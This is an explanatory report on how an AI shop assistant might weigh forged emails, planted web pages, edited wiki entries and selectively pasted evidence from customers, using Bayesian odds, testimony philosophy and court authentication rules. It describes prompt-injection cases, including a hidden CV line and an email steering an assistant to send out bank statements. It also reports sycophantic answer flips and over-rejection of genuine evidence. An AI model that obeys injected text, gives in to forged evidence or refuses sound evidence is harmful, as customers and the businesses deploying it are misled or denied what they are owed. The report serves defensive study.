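# Evidence supplied by the user in disputes with AI assistants: forged documents, planted web pages and how much weight they deserve

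## Disputes in which the user supplies the evidence

Users who dispute an AI assistant's answer can supply evidence, such as a paragraph copied from a contract, a photograph of a letter, a link to a web page or the name of a shared file. The assistant must then decide whether to change its answer. This is hard because the user often stands to gain if the assistant accepts the evidence, and because people can forge all of these kinds of evidence. They can also plant a page or file where the assistant's own search will find it, so that the assistant finds support for a false claim when it checks. But sometimes the user's document is genuine and the assistant's answer is wrong.

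From here on, this report uses an invented example. A shop puts an assistant on its website and gives it the shop's policy text, which sets a return period of 30 days. A customer asks to return a coat bought 60 days ago. The assistant answers that the 30 days are over. The customer insists that the return period is 90 days, which is the disputed claim. The customer is the other party, meaning the person on the opposite side of the dispute. As evidence, the customer offers a passage of policy text pasted into the chat, a screenshot of an email in which the shop's staff confirm 90 days, the address of a web page that gives the same figure, and an entry in the shop's help wiki, which customers can edit.

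The return period could be ninety days. Shops extend their return periods for holidays, staff grant exceptions, and the assistant's copy of the policy may be out of date. So the assistant cannot settle the dispute by repeating the policy the shop gave it.

### What the model has to go on

According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), a language model answers a factual question using both the knowledge that training left in its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the information in its context (the text available to it when it answers). The shop's assistant may have picked up in training that many shops allow 30 days, but it can only get this shop's rule from the context. When information in the context changes the answer a model would otherwise have given, Shapira and colleagues call the change in-context updating. They regard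 it as useful on the whole, since the context can supply a missing fact or correct an outdated one.

Everything the customer offers reaches the model through this same context. The pasted passage is part of the customer's message, and the screenshot arrives as a grid of small patches that the model processes alongside the words. If the assistant searches, the software around the model fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. Developers call this step retrieval. The search may cover the open web or a corpus, which is a fixed set of files such as a company's help pages.

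A model has no firm internal boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's messages and retrieved web pages. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers add labels, such as the address of a retrieved page or a marker that opens the user's turn, and train models to respect them, but David C regards these measures as additions to a technology that does not itself make the distinction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of attacks on assistants that browse the web, likewise describes applications in which the developer's instructions and strangers' web pages share one text without a reliable boundary.

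Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic) answered correctly. They added a statement endorsing a wrong option to each question and varied the statement's apparent source. The models followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user's own belief, and they followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy rose. In one comparison, the wrong answer came either from a lookup tool that the model had called or from a user who said the tool had returned it. The user's report moved most of the models nearly as much as the tool's result did. The experiment used exam questions rather than customer disputes, but a customer in a dispute can also paste only a second-hand report of the evidence.

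### Giving in, for good reasons and bad

Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to go along with the user. In *factual* sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues use the term, the model moves towards a mistaken belief that the user has offered without support. A flip is a change from the model's first answer to the one the user asserts. Flipping from a right answer to a wrong one is called regressive sycophancy, and flipping from a wrong answer to a right one is called progressive sycophancy.

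The two terms come from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and then challenged the answers. *FIGS* (2026), a paper proposing a rival test, lists the four strengths of challenge, from weakest to strongest, as a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Each strength added its element to those of the weaker ones, and the fabricated citation in the strongest was a small piece of forged evidence. *SycEval* found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases, and the challenges with citations produced the most regressive flips. All three models are now old. A later audit of the same benchmark, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), traced some of the gaps *SycEval* had reported to the wording of its templates, but the models in the audit also gave in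 at every strength of challenge.

The 58.19% figure also needs care because it combines changes in both directions. A model that corrects itself after a sound objection raises the score, as does a model that gives in wrongly. *FIGS* criticises the benchmark for this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to study how sycophancy arises in training, concentrates on regressive flips because a progressive flip is "not clearly an error".

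Sorting flips by whether the final answer was right ignores why the assistant changed its answer. Suppose the customer offers no evidence and merely says "90 days" five times, the assistant gives in, and it turns out that the shop did extend its returns that month. The flip was progressive, but the assistant reasoned badly. Or suppose the customer's email is an excellent forgery, consistent with everything the assistant can look up. An assistant that moves some way towards 90 days may end up wrong without having done anything foolish. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer proves correct, since the model, like the shop's assistant, has no access to the answer key. Builders who have the answer key can use "regressive" and "progressive" to count results, but whether a particular piece of evidence should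 have moved the assistant depends on its weight, which the next section shows how to calculate.

### False facts and injected instructions

Material from outsiders can also mislead an assistant through prompt injection, which people easily confuse with forged evidence. In prompt injection, text that an application gives the model to work on contains instructions, and the model carries them out. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV ordering a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the applicant, and the system does so. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, calls the attack direct when the user's own input alters the model's behaviour and indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as a website or a file. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it more narrowly, with the attacker always a third party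 and never the user.

Forged evidence misleads an assistant about the facts without telling it what to do. For example, a customer seeking a refund might paste a forged policy passage that gives the return period as 90 days, leaving the assistant to conclude that the refund is due. If the passage also included an order to issue the refund at once, that order would be an injected instruction, and the 90-day figure would still be false evidence.

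The difference matters in practice because the usual rule against injection does nothing about false facts. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models groups documents, search results and tool results together as "conversational inputs" and asks Claude to treat any instructions inside them as information. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 statement of how its models should behave, had much the same rule for quoted text, images, attachments and tool outputs, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. An assistant can follow this rule exactly and still accept the customer's forgery, because the rule covers whether to obey a text, not how far to believe the information in it.

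False evidence and injected instructions can overlap. OpenAI gives the example of an email whose misinformation leads an assistant to look up its user's bank statements and send them to the attacker, so that false facts have the same effect as a command. OpenAI also concedes, in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, that for filters that screen incoming text, detecting a well-developed attack becomes the same problem as detecting a lie. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested several types of injection on models that write compliance documents. Falsified facts succeeded nearly every time against most models, while several models did well against attempts to override their instructions. Some of the falsification consisted of telling the model that a figure was wrong and needed changing, which is close to an instruction, so the gap may be smaller when a customer presents a forged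 policy. The discussion from here on covers only false evidence.

### Four routes into the conversation

Supplied evidence is text or images that the user puts directly into the conversation. A planted source reaches the assistant through its own search of the web or a document collection. These four routes differ in who can add material and in how much the assistant can find out about that person.

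The customer controls every character of pasted text, and the assistant can tell nothing about its origin except that it came in the customer's message. Copying removes the context of the original page, such as the site's address and the date of the last change, so a passage copied faithfully from the shop's website looks the same as one the customer typed a minute ago. The assistant can compare the content with information it has from elsewhere, beginning with the shop's own policy text. Without such a comparison, even a crude forgery may work, as it did on an AI-run vending machine in a newsroom.

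The customer controls the letterhead, sender's address and time shown in a screenshot, even though these details make an image feel more solid. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for image input to Claude, the software shrinks pictures above a size limit and then divides them into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude receives none of the file's metadata, which can include the date and the device. The documentation also warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and that nobody should rely on it to detect fakes.

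Some files have a signed record of where they came from. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a cryptographically signed note that follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. But the note is in the metadata, so separate software has to read it before the picture reaches the model, and it does not identify who wrote the content.

Anyone can publish a web page, including the customer. The assistant can usually see a page's address and text, and often a date that the page's owner chose. It may recognise the shop's own domain, but it can rarely tell who wrote a page on an unfamiliar site or why. Anthropic's guidance recommends only appropriate scepticism towards low-quality or unreliable websites, which leaves the assistant to judge quality. Many pages are also wrong without any intent to deceive, such as a discount site still listing an offer from two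 winters ago. Because the assistant does the searching, the result looks like a check on the customer, even though the customer may have written the page. A web search is an independent check only if the customer could not have arranged what it finds.

The shop's document collection is the safest of the four if only the shop's staff can write to it, but customers can also edit the help wiki in the example. When the assistant searches for "return period" and retrieves an entry that gives 90 days, the entry comes from the shop's own site, under the shop's name, next to pages that the staff wrote. Anthropic's guidance gives more trust to the operator, the business that deploys the assistant, than to the user, and a wiki that customers can edit can make a user's words look like the operator's. The assistant can tell the difference only if the developer passes along information about who wrote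 the text. For example, if each retrieved passage comes with the name of the account that last edited it and the date, the assistant can see that a customer changed the figure yesterday.

### The two errors

The shop's assistant can err by accepting a forged document, in which case the shop refunds a coat when it owed no refund, and perhaps many more once other people hear about it. It can also err by rejecting a genuine document, such as a real email from the shop's staff, and then the customer loses the price of the coat.

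Engineers who defend an assistant against forgeries are more likely to notice an accepted forgery than wrongly rejected genuine evidence, because the forgery looks like a breach, while a wrongly refused customer may just leave. In its guidance, Anthropic counts undue caution as a real harm and says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. In measurements, a model that makes fewer errors of one kind can make more of the other. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was right. Claude Opus 5 looked much better than Claude Sonnet 5 when the user made the suggestion, adopting it 21% of the time against 78%. But Opus 5 also rejected many correct suggestions, since it adopted only 27% of those from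 the reliable source, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

System prompts that warned a model against deferring to the user, without mentioning other sources, lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. If developers tune an assistant only against forged evidence, it will probably start refusing genuine emails too, and a test that counts only wrongly granted refunds will show this as an improvement.

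## How much evidence from the other party should count

The customer's screenshot of an email should move the assistant some distance towards 90 days, and Bayes' rule gives the distance. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 49 mean one chance that a claim is true for every 49 that it is false, which is a probability of 2%. When new evidence arrives,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

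The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by five, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the customer just repeats "90 days", the ratio is close to 1, because customers who are wrong repeat themselves about as readily as customers who are right.

For a document, the ratio depends on three chances. Call the first *a*, the chance that a customer with a true claim sends a document like this one. It is well below 1, since many customers who are right saw the 90 days on a poster or heard it from a cashier. A customer with a false claim can send such a document in two ways. It may be genuine but misleading, such as a real email about last winter's extension, and the chance of that is *m*. Or the customer may have forged it, and the chance of that is *f*, the forgery rate.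 One document cannot be both, so the two chances add up:

likelihood ratio = *a* / (*m* + *f*)

Since *a* is a probability, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (*m* + *f*), however convincing the document looks. A better-looking document has a higher ratio only if its look is hard to forge, because then few false claims come with documents of that quality and *f* is low. A letterhead that anyone can copy in a minute does not lower *f*.

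Suppose the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 49 for 90 days, because the shop's policy text gives 30 and is seldom out of date. Suppose also that half the customers with a true claim could produce such an email (*a* = 0.5) and that 2% of those with a false claim have a genuine but misleading one (*m* = 0.02). These inputs are illustrative. The table shows the results for three forgery rates, and the largest effect any document could have if every customer with a true claim sent one.

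| Forgery rate *f* | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 90 days | Upper limit of the ratio | Probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 34% | 50 | 51% |
| 0.08 | 5 | 9% | 10 | 17% |
| 0.23 | 2 | 4% | 4 | 8% |

Even when nobody forges anything, the email brings the probability of a 90-day return window to only 34%, because 90 days was already improbable and some real emails mislead. The starting odds matter as much as the document. If the coat dispute happens in December, and the shop has extended its returns in one of every five Decembers, the odds start at 1 to 4. The same email, with a forgery rate of 0.08, then brings the probability to 56%.

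### Estimating the forgery rate

The forgery rate, *f*, is the share of false claims that are supported by a forgery, and builders can easily confuse it with the share of documents that are forged. In 1,000 disputes like the one about the coat, with *f* at 0.08, 20 customers are right, and ten of them send an email. Of the 980 who are wrong, about 78 send a forgery and about 20 send a genuine email that misleads. The assistant receives about 108 emails, of which 73% are forgeries. A builder who took that 73% for *f* would calculate a ratio of 0.67 instead of the correct 5, and would conclude that sending an email should count against the customer.

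To estimate *f* properly, a builder needs a sample of closed disputes in which staff have established who was right, including disputes in which the customer sent nothing. Staff can settle many of them by checking the shop's outgoing mail and the history of its policy page. The estimate is the number of false claims that came with a forgery, divided by the number of false claims. It is likely to be too low, because staff will miss good forgeries. Even if none of 100 false claims came with a forgery, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% level of confidence, which would cut the ratio in the example from 25 to 10.

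Published figures are of little help. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the US federal judiciary, included in its May meeting papers an article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel that cites two insurance figures. The loss adjuster McLarens saw suspected fake documents in its UK claims rise by 300% in the first quarter of 2023, and Allianz warned of a similar jump in manipulated images, videos and documents. Both figures give growth without a starting level and count only suspected fakes, so nobody can get *f* from them. They are still a reason to expect that a rate from a few years ago is now too low.

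Where a builder has no records, the next best guide is the cost of forging the evidence. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal system in which the cost of producing a piece of evidence depends on how the person really behaved. Evidence can then distinguish people who behaved differently, even if all of it can be faked, so long as faking it costs more than having it honestly. The price of a coat justifies the few minutes with an image editor needed to fake a screenshot, but would hardly justify setting up a convincing company website with a history of several years. One should therefore expect *f* to differ between a £5 voucher and a £900 coat, and between kinds of evidence.

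The forgery rate *f* also depends on how the assistant behaves. If it refunds coats based on a screenshot and customers tell each other, next month's rate will be higher than the one the builder measured. Rates taken from the years when human staff handled returns may be off for the same reason, so a builder does better to use a range for *f* than a single number. The range can be wide when *f* is much smaller than *m*, because *f* then has little effect on the ratio. In the example, cutting *f* from 0.005 to zero raises the ratio only from 20 to 25.

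### Evidence that one side has selected

A customer can also mislead the assistant with only genuine material, by choosing which of it to show. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is equally likely to come up heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head would normally double the odds that the coin favours heads, but Yudkowsky argues that after this report the probability that it does "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

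The same report of three heads can imply very different probabilities, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at any of them, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 89%. If the speaker looked at all ten and then named three of the heads at random, the listener has learned only that there were at least three, which is common with either coin, and the probability is 59%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability falls to 6%.

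In the shop's case, the customer may have pasted one true sentence from the policy page and left out the next, which limits the 90 days to furniture. This kind of selection raises *m*, and the more material the customer has to choose from, the more it does so. Suppose each of the shop's emails and web pages has a 0.2% chance of seeming to support 90 days when the period is really 30. A customer who can search ten of them will find a misleading one about 2% of the time, which is the value of *m* in the example. A customer who can search a hundred will find one about 18% of the time, and then even a genuine email has a ratio below 3.

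An assistant can discount selected evidence too heavily. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an all-purpose excuse for throwing out unwelcome evidence. Selection reduces the likelihood ratio, but brings it to 1 only if people with false claims find something suitable as often as people with true ones. Most customers whose period is 30 days could search their whole inbox without finding an email from the shop that gives 90.

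What the customer leaves out is also evidence. In the example, half the customers with true claims send an email, and only a tenth of those with false claims do. If a customer sends nothing when asked, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and the probability of 90 days drops from 2% to about 1%. The effect is small because half of the honest customers have no email to send. It would be large if the shop always confirmed such exceptions in writing. Weak evidence can also lower the probability when strong evidence should exist. According to *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a reader who knows that an advocate has picked the best items available may rightly believe a claim less after seeing a poor one. If a customer describes a long exchange with a named manager and then supplies a crop showing only "yes, 90 is fine", the assistant can reasonably wonder about the rest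 of the exchange.

Economists have shown that a sceptical reader can learn everything without an opponent to bring out the other side. Suppose staff emails can promise 90, 60 or 45 days, and customers can hide an email but not alter it. Customers with 90-day emails show them. A reader who knows this assumes that anyone who stays silent has 60 days at most, so customers with 60-day emails show theirs too, to avoid being taken for people with 45. In the end only customers with nothing to show stay silent.

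Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, state the conditions for such a result. The party must supply information that the reader can verify, and the reader must reason strategically and be well informed about the facts at issue and what the party wants. If the reader lacks these advantages, adding rival parties does not generally make up for this, although it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed or when the reader is trying to serve the parties' welfare.

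The shop's assistant meets some of these conditions. It knows what the customer wants, and it may know what a genuine confirmation would contain if the developer has supplied that information. But a customer who can forge an email has no need to reveal a disappointing one, so the chain of inference cannot start until the assistant can verify where the email came from. Experiments with people also suggest that readers are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders could disclose or withhold private information that receivers had to guess. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers who did not get repeated feedback were too trusting about what they had not seen. An assistant that never learns how its disputes turned out is in a similar position, though the experiment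 did not test language models.

The shop also has a stake in the dispute. It chose the assistant's policy text and may have neglected to add the December extension. The customer, like the opposing party in a court case, has a motive to point this out. No one else in the chat does, which is a reason to hear the customer out.

### Trust by default or trust with grounds

Philosophers were debating testimony, meaning what people tell one another, long before anyone tried to estimate a forgery rate, and much of that debate is about what a hearer should do without such an estimate.

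Some philosophers hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them by default. Thomas Reid, in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that people naturally tend to tell the truth and have a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), added that nobody could have justified this trust by checking, because most of what a person would check against also came from other people. Tyler Burge, in "Content Preservation" (1993), stated the principle that a hearer may accept what they understand and someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

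The default works well where the speaker has nothing to gain. When a user tells an assistant that the printer shows error code 50, the assistant should believe it without asking for proof. In the coat dispute the default is much weaker. The assistant already has a stronger reason on the other side, the shop's policy text, so Burge's principle does not oblige it to accept 90 days. The email also involves two speakers, because the staff member vouches for the 90 days and the customer vouches that the staff member wrote the email. Trusting the shop's staff doesn't help unless they did write it, and the assistant has only the word of the customer, who stands to gain the price of a coat. Coady's argument concerns testimony as a whole, and people who are usually truthful can still be unreliable in the few statements that earn them a refund.

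David Hume belongs to the opposite tradition. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. The same comparison can be made with odds. A document makes a claim more probable than not only if the prior odds multiplied by *a* exceed *m* + *f*. In the example with *f* at 0.08, the product is about 0.01 and the sum is 0.10, so the email fails Hume's test by a factor of ten.

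Richard Price, replying to Hume in 1767, objected that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Readers believe a newspaper that prints the winning lottery number, though that number had perhaps one chance in a million of being drawn. They are right to, because a careless newspaper would be just as unlikely to print that particular number. The strength of a report depends on how likely that exact report would be if the claim were false, and a specific detail can make it very unlikely. A staff email with an eight-digit ticket number that matches the shop's records is far stronger evidence than one without, since a forger would have to guess the number. But the customer might have a real ticket about some other purchase, so the match brings *f* close to zero and leaves *m* where it was until the assistant can read the ticket itself.

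Elizabeth Fricker was more moderate than Hume in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She argued that the hearer should assess whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, but need not justify trust in testimony in general. This fits a dispute about money better than Reid's default does, but an assistant has little to assess. It usually meets the customer once, in writing, and a liar can write a calm, plausible message about as easily as an honest person can. An assistant that insisted on positive grounds for the speaker's sincerity would reject most genuine emails.

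Coady's point applies especially to an assistant, because nearly all the information a language model has is text that other people wrote, including the shop's policy. If it demanded independent grounds for all testimony, it would have almost no basis for judging any claim. It has to trust something by default, and the policy text is a sensible choice because the customer could not have written it.

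For someone building an assistant, the two traditions amount to different guesses about *f* when nobody has measured it. Reid's default makes sense if the rate is low, and Fricker's demand makes sense if it is high. This simplifies the debate, since Burge argued for a right to believe that does not rest on evidence of reliability at all. But the assistant has to move its estimate by some amount, and once there are records for a given kind of claim, that amount should be based on them.

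### Refusing to be moved

An assistant could also ignore the other party's evidence entirely. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He found other fringe authors almost as persuasive, though their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should ignore the arguments and accept the professors' view. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, he writes, convincingness "provides no evidence either way".

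This reasoning is sound when *a* equals *m* + *f*, which makes the ratio 1. For the coat, that would take a forgery rate of 0.48, meaning that nearly half of all customers who are wrong send forged emails. A shop known for paying out on screenshots might see a rate that high, but a builder should have evidence of it before treating every email as worthless.

Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also grants that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. On the Bronze Age, he defers to people better placed to judge instead of keeping his first opinion. The corresponding step for an assistant is to ask the shop's staff rather than repeat "30 days". Evidence has an advantage over arguments here because it can be easier to check. Alexander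 would have needed years of study to test Velikovsky's claims, whereas one look at the shop's outgoing mail can settle whether an email is real.

A cleverer argument for the same refusal starts from knowledge. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman published it, with a reply, in his book *Thought* (1973). Suppose the assistant knows that the return period is 30 days. Then the period is 30 days, and any evidence against that is misleading. The assistant can therefore know in advance that any evidence the customer offers for a 90-day period will be misleading. It makes no sense to be guided by evidence one knows to be misleading, so the assistant may ignore all of the customer's evidence. The same reasoning would let anyone ignore evidence against anything they know. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox because each step looks acceptable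 but the conclusion would justify a closed mind.

Harman replied that the argument treats knowledge as something a person cannot lose. The assistant may know today that any contrary evidence would be misleading. Once it has seen a credible email, it may no longer know that the period is 30 days, in which case it no longer knows that the email is misleading. Roy Sorensen later explained the oddity through the conditional "if there is evidence against this, it is misleading". A person can know this conditional but cannot use it to conclude that the evidence is misleading, because learning that such evidence exists removes the reason for believing the conditional.

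Harman's reply leaves a gap, because a single weak piece of evidence need not destroy knowledge, and the argument would then still permit the assistant to ignore it. In "The Dogmatism Puzzle" (2014), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio places the fault in the disposition to disregard evidence, which does harm when a person only seems to know. This reply is more useful for somebody building an assistant, because the assistant can't tell its confidence in a correct 30-day policy from its confidence in an outdated one. A rule to ignore evidence whenever the assistant knows the answer therefore becomes, in practice, a rule to ignore evidence whenever it is confident.

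An assistant that gave 30 days a probability of exactly 1 could never change its mind, because the odds for 90 days would be zero, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. An assistant that starts at 98% for 30 days can correctly judge that a lone email with a ratio of 5 is probably misleading, since the chance of 90 days is still only 9%. But it should use that 9% as the starting point when it weighs the next document. If a second document with the same ratio turns up, and the two don't come from the same source, the odds become 25 to 49 and the probability 34%. An assistant that dismissed each document as misleading would stay at 2% however many arrived.

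### What courts ask of the person who offers an item

Courts have long dealt with evidence from parties who want to win. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence puts the first burden on the party offering an item. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) explain in *Authenticating Digital Evidence* that this party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable finding that the item is what the party claims it is, and that the same rule covers emails, texts and web pages.

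This standard is easy to meet. The UNC School of Government's guide to North Carolina's version of the rule cites one case in which a court accepted photographs of text messages because the recipient and the detective who photographed them both testified, and another in which the court admitted phone records and left their accuracy to the jury. By that standard, the customer could get the screenshot admitted by testifying "this is the email I received". Johnson (2025) would lower the requirement further in some cases. On the usual reading, the proponent must support whatever facts make the item relevant, but Johnson argues that the text of the rule requires support only for what the proponent claims about it. A customer who claimed only "this picture was on my phone" could then meet the requirement easily, but the picture would be very weak evidence of the return period.

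Authentication determines whether the jury may see an item, and the jury then decides how much to believe it. Builders tend to treat these as one question. In the example with 1,000 disputes, about 30 of the 108 emails are genuine, and only ten of those 30 come from customers who are right. So even if an assistant confirmed beyond doubt that the shop had sent the email, the chance that the customer is right would be 34%, the same as when nobody forges. The assistant would still need to find out which purchases the email covers.

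Courts can set a low bar at first because they have other protections. Witnesses testify under oath, opponents can cross-examine them, and a party who cheats risks serious penalties. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California court found that two video exhibits were deepfakes, meaning AI-generated imitations of a real person, and dismissed the plaintiffs' whole case as a sanction. The court remained suspicious of other exhibits but had neither the money nor the expertise to examine them. The customer in the chat faces no cross-examination and usually no penalty. An assistant that used the courts' first test to decide what to believe would believe nearly everything.

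The test may now be too weak even for courts. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia federal court accepted a disputed recording after a person who knew the defendant's voice identified it. But according to notes that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discussed in May, deepfakes are a problem precisely because they can fool people who know the voice. The committee has therefore drafted an additional rule, 901(c). *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out its two steps. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find so. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. The emails in the example would fail the second step, since only 27% of them are genuine.

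The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption. Few courts have dealt with the problem so far. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having handled a deepfake issue, though that count would not include undetected fakes. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from an advocacy group, refers to a symposium in October 2026 on whether the draft is needed.

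The first step of the draft rule is the part an assistant can borrow. The Iowa Court of Appeals took the same approach in *State v. Amyda* (2026), where a defendant claimed that a video of him was a deepfake but offered nothing to support the claim. The court called this bare conjecture and held that the trial court was right to admit the video. The committee worries about what lawyers call the liar's dividend, in which the existence of good fakes lets people cast doubt on anything. For an assistant, *f* already accounts for the fact that customers can forge emails, which brought the ratio down from 25 to 5. To give the email even less weight, the assistant needs a specific reason to doubt it, such as a sender's address that the shop has never used.

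## Checking pasted documents and citations

A user can change anything in a pasted passage, so reading it closely will expose only a careless forgery, such as a shop policy dated before the shop opened. To learn much more, the assistant has to check sources outside the passage.

The assistant should check whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether its author has authority on the question, and whether the assistant can obtain a copy by a route the customer does not control. This order saves effort, since nobody needs to read a source that does not exist. But the last check affects the results of the others. Opening the customer's own link does not confirm that a policy page is genuine, because the customer may control the page.

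### Public works and private records

How the assistant can answer these questions depends on whether the source is public. Journal articles, statutes, company filings and pages on the shop's website are public, so the assistant can find copies without the customer's help.

Emails, contracts, meeting minutes and doctors' notes are private records, so a web search will not find them, and failing to find one is not evidence against it. To check one, the assistant needs either a register kept by someone other than the user, such as a shop's log of outgoing mail, or a person or office whose contact details it had before the dispute began.

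Some documents need checks on both their origin and their content. Suppose a patient pastes a discharge note in which a hospital doctor recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. Only the hospital can confirm that the doctor wrote the note, but the assistant can compare the dose with published guidance. It should do this even if it has no doubts about the note, because genuine notes also contain mistakes. If the dose is dangerous, the assistant can say so without first finding out who wrote the note.

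### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

To check a cited article, the assistant can search an index such as PubMed, which covers medicine, or Crossref, where publishers register permanent identifiers for their articles. It should not rely on the model's memory, which doesn't include articles published after its training. An invented article in a plausible journal can also look as familiar to the model as a real one.

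Honest users get years and co-authors wrong, so the assistant should search by title and subject before it concludes that an article does not exist. If a careful search of an index that should include the article finds nothing, the citation is probably false. The user may still be honest, since chatbots invent citations and people copy them in good faith.

A forger can avoid this check by citing a real source for something it does not contain. The assistant therefore has to find the supporting passage and read the text around it. In the coat dispute, the next sentence on the returns page limits the 90 days to furniture. The page may also have changed since the purchase. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, and a copy from the week of the sale is better evidence than today's version.

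The shop's mail log can do the same for the customer's email, and the coat example shows how much. Before any check, the email had a likelihood ratio of 5. Suppose forged emails never appear in the log, and reading the full text exposes nine in ten genuine but misleading emails without wrongly excluding any that support the claim.

| What the assistant finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of 90 days |
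|---|---|---|
| It checks nothing | 5 | 9% |
| The email is in the log | 25 | 34% |
| The email is in the log and its full text covers the coat | 250 | 84% |
| The email is missing from a log that holds 95% of staff emails | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| The email is missing from a log that holds 60% of staff emails | 2.3 | 4% |

Most of the gain comes from reading the email in full. Checking the log rules out forgeries but not genuine emails that mislead, which are about twice as common as emails from customers who are right.

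The last two rows matter for customers with genuine emails. An email missing from a log with large gaps should still count slightly in the customer's favour. With these figures, a missing email counts against the customer only if the log holds more than about five in six of the emails staff send. A builder should measure that share before letting the assistant treat a missing entry as proof of forgery. If staff answer customers from their own phones, that alone would make the log unreliable.

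### Whether the author has authority

The shop decides its own return period, so even a genuine manufacturer's leaflet or consumer-advice article cannot establish it. A real email from an employee may not establish an exception either, if that employee had no power to grant one. The assistant cannot tell from the email who has this power, so the developer has to supply the rule, for example that only store managers can extend a return period and that they record each extension against the order number.

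Authority also depends on the question. A cardiologist is an authority on heart disease but not on how many people in Portugal have a rare skin condition. A user's claim to be a cardiologist is itself supplied evidence, and anyone can make it. An assistant can reasonably use the claim to choose how technical its answer should be. It has much less reason to change a factual statement because of the claim, unless the user's profession gives them access to information that the assistant lacks.

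### A route the user does not control

To confirm a document with a known contact, the assistant should take the contact's details from its own configuration or the shop's staff directory, because a telephone number in a forged letter may belong to the forger. Web addresses carry the same risk, so the assistant should go to the shop's site using the address the developer gave it and look for the page from there.

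A customer may also say they have already done the check, for example by pasting what looks like a search result. This is still evidence supplied by the user, but models tend to treat it like a result they got from a tool themselves. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a user's report of a tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the result itself.

Many mail servers sign outgoing emails under a standard called DKIM, and software can verify the signature with a key that the sender's domain publishes. If the customer uploads the original message file, the assistant's software can confirm that the shop's domain signed that text. It cannot do this with text copied into the chat or a photograph of the screen, because neither includes the signature. Even if the signature is valid, the sender may not have had the authority to promise 90 days. A genuine email can also fail the check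 if the shop has replaced its key since sending it or a program altered the message slightly on the way.

If the assistant cannot independently check the email, the email keeps its original weight, which is 5 in the example. The assistant should not raise this number because the email is well written, or lower it because the customer didn't provide proof that nobody in their position could have.

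### How models react to fabricated sources

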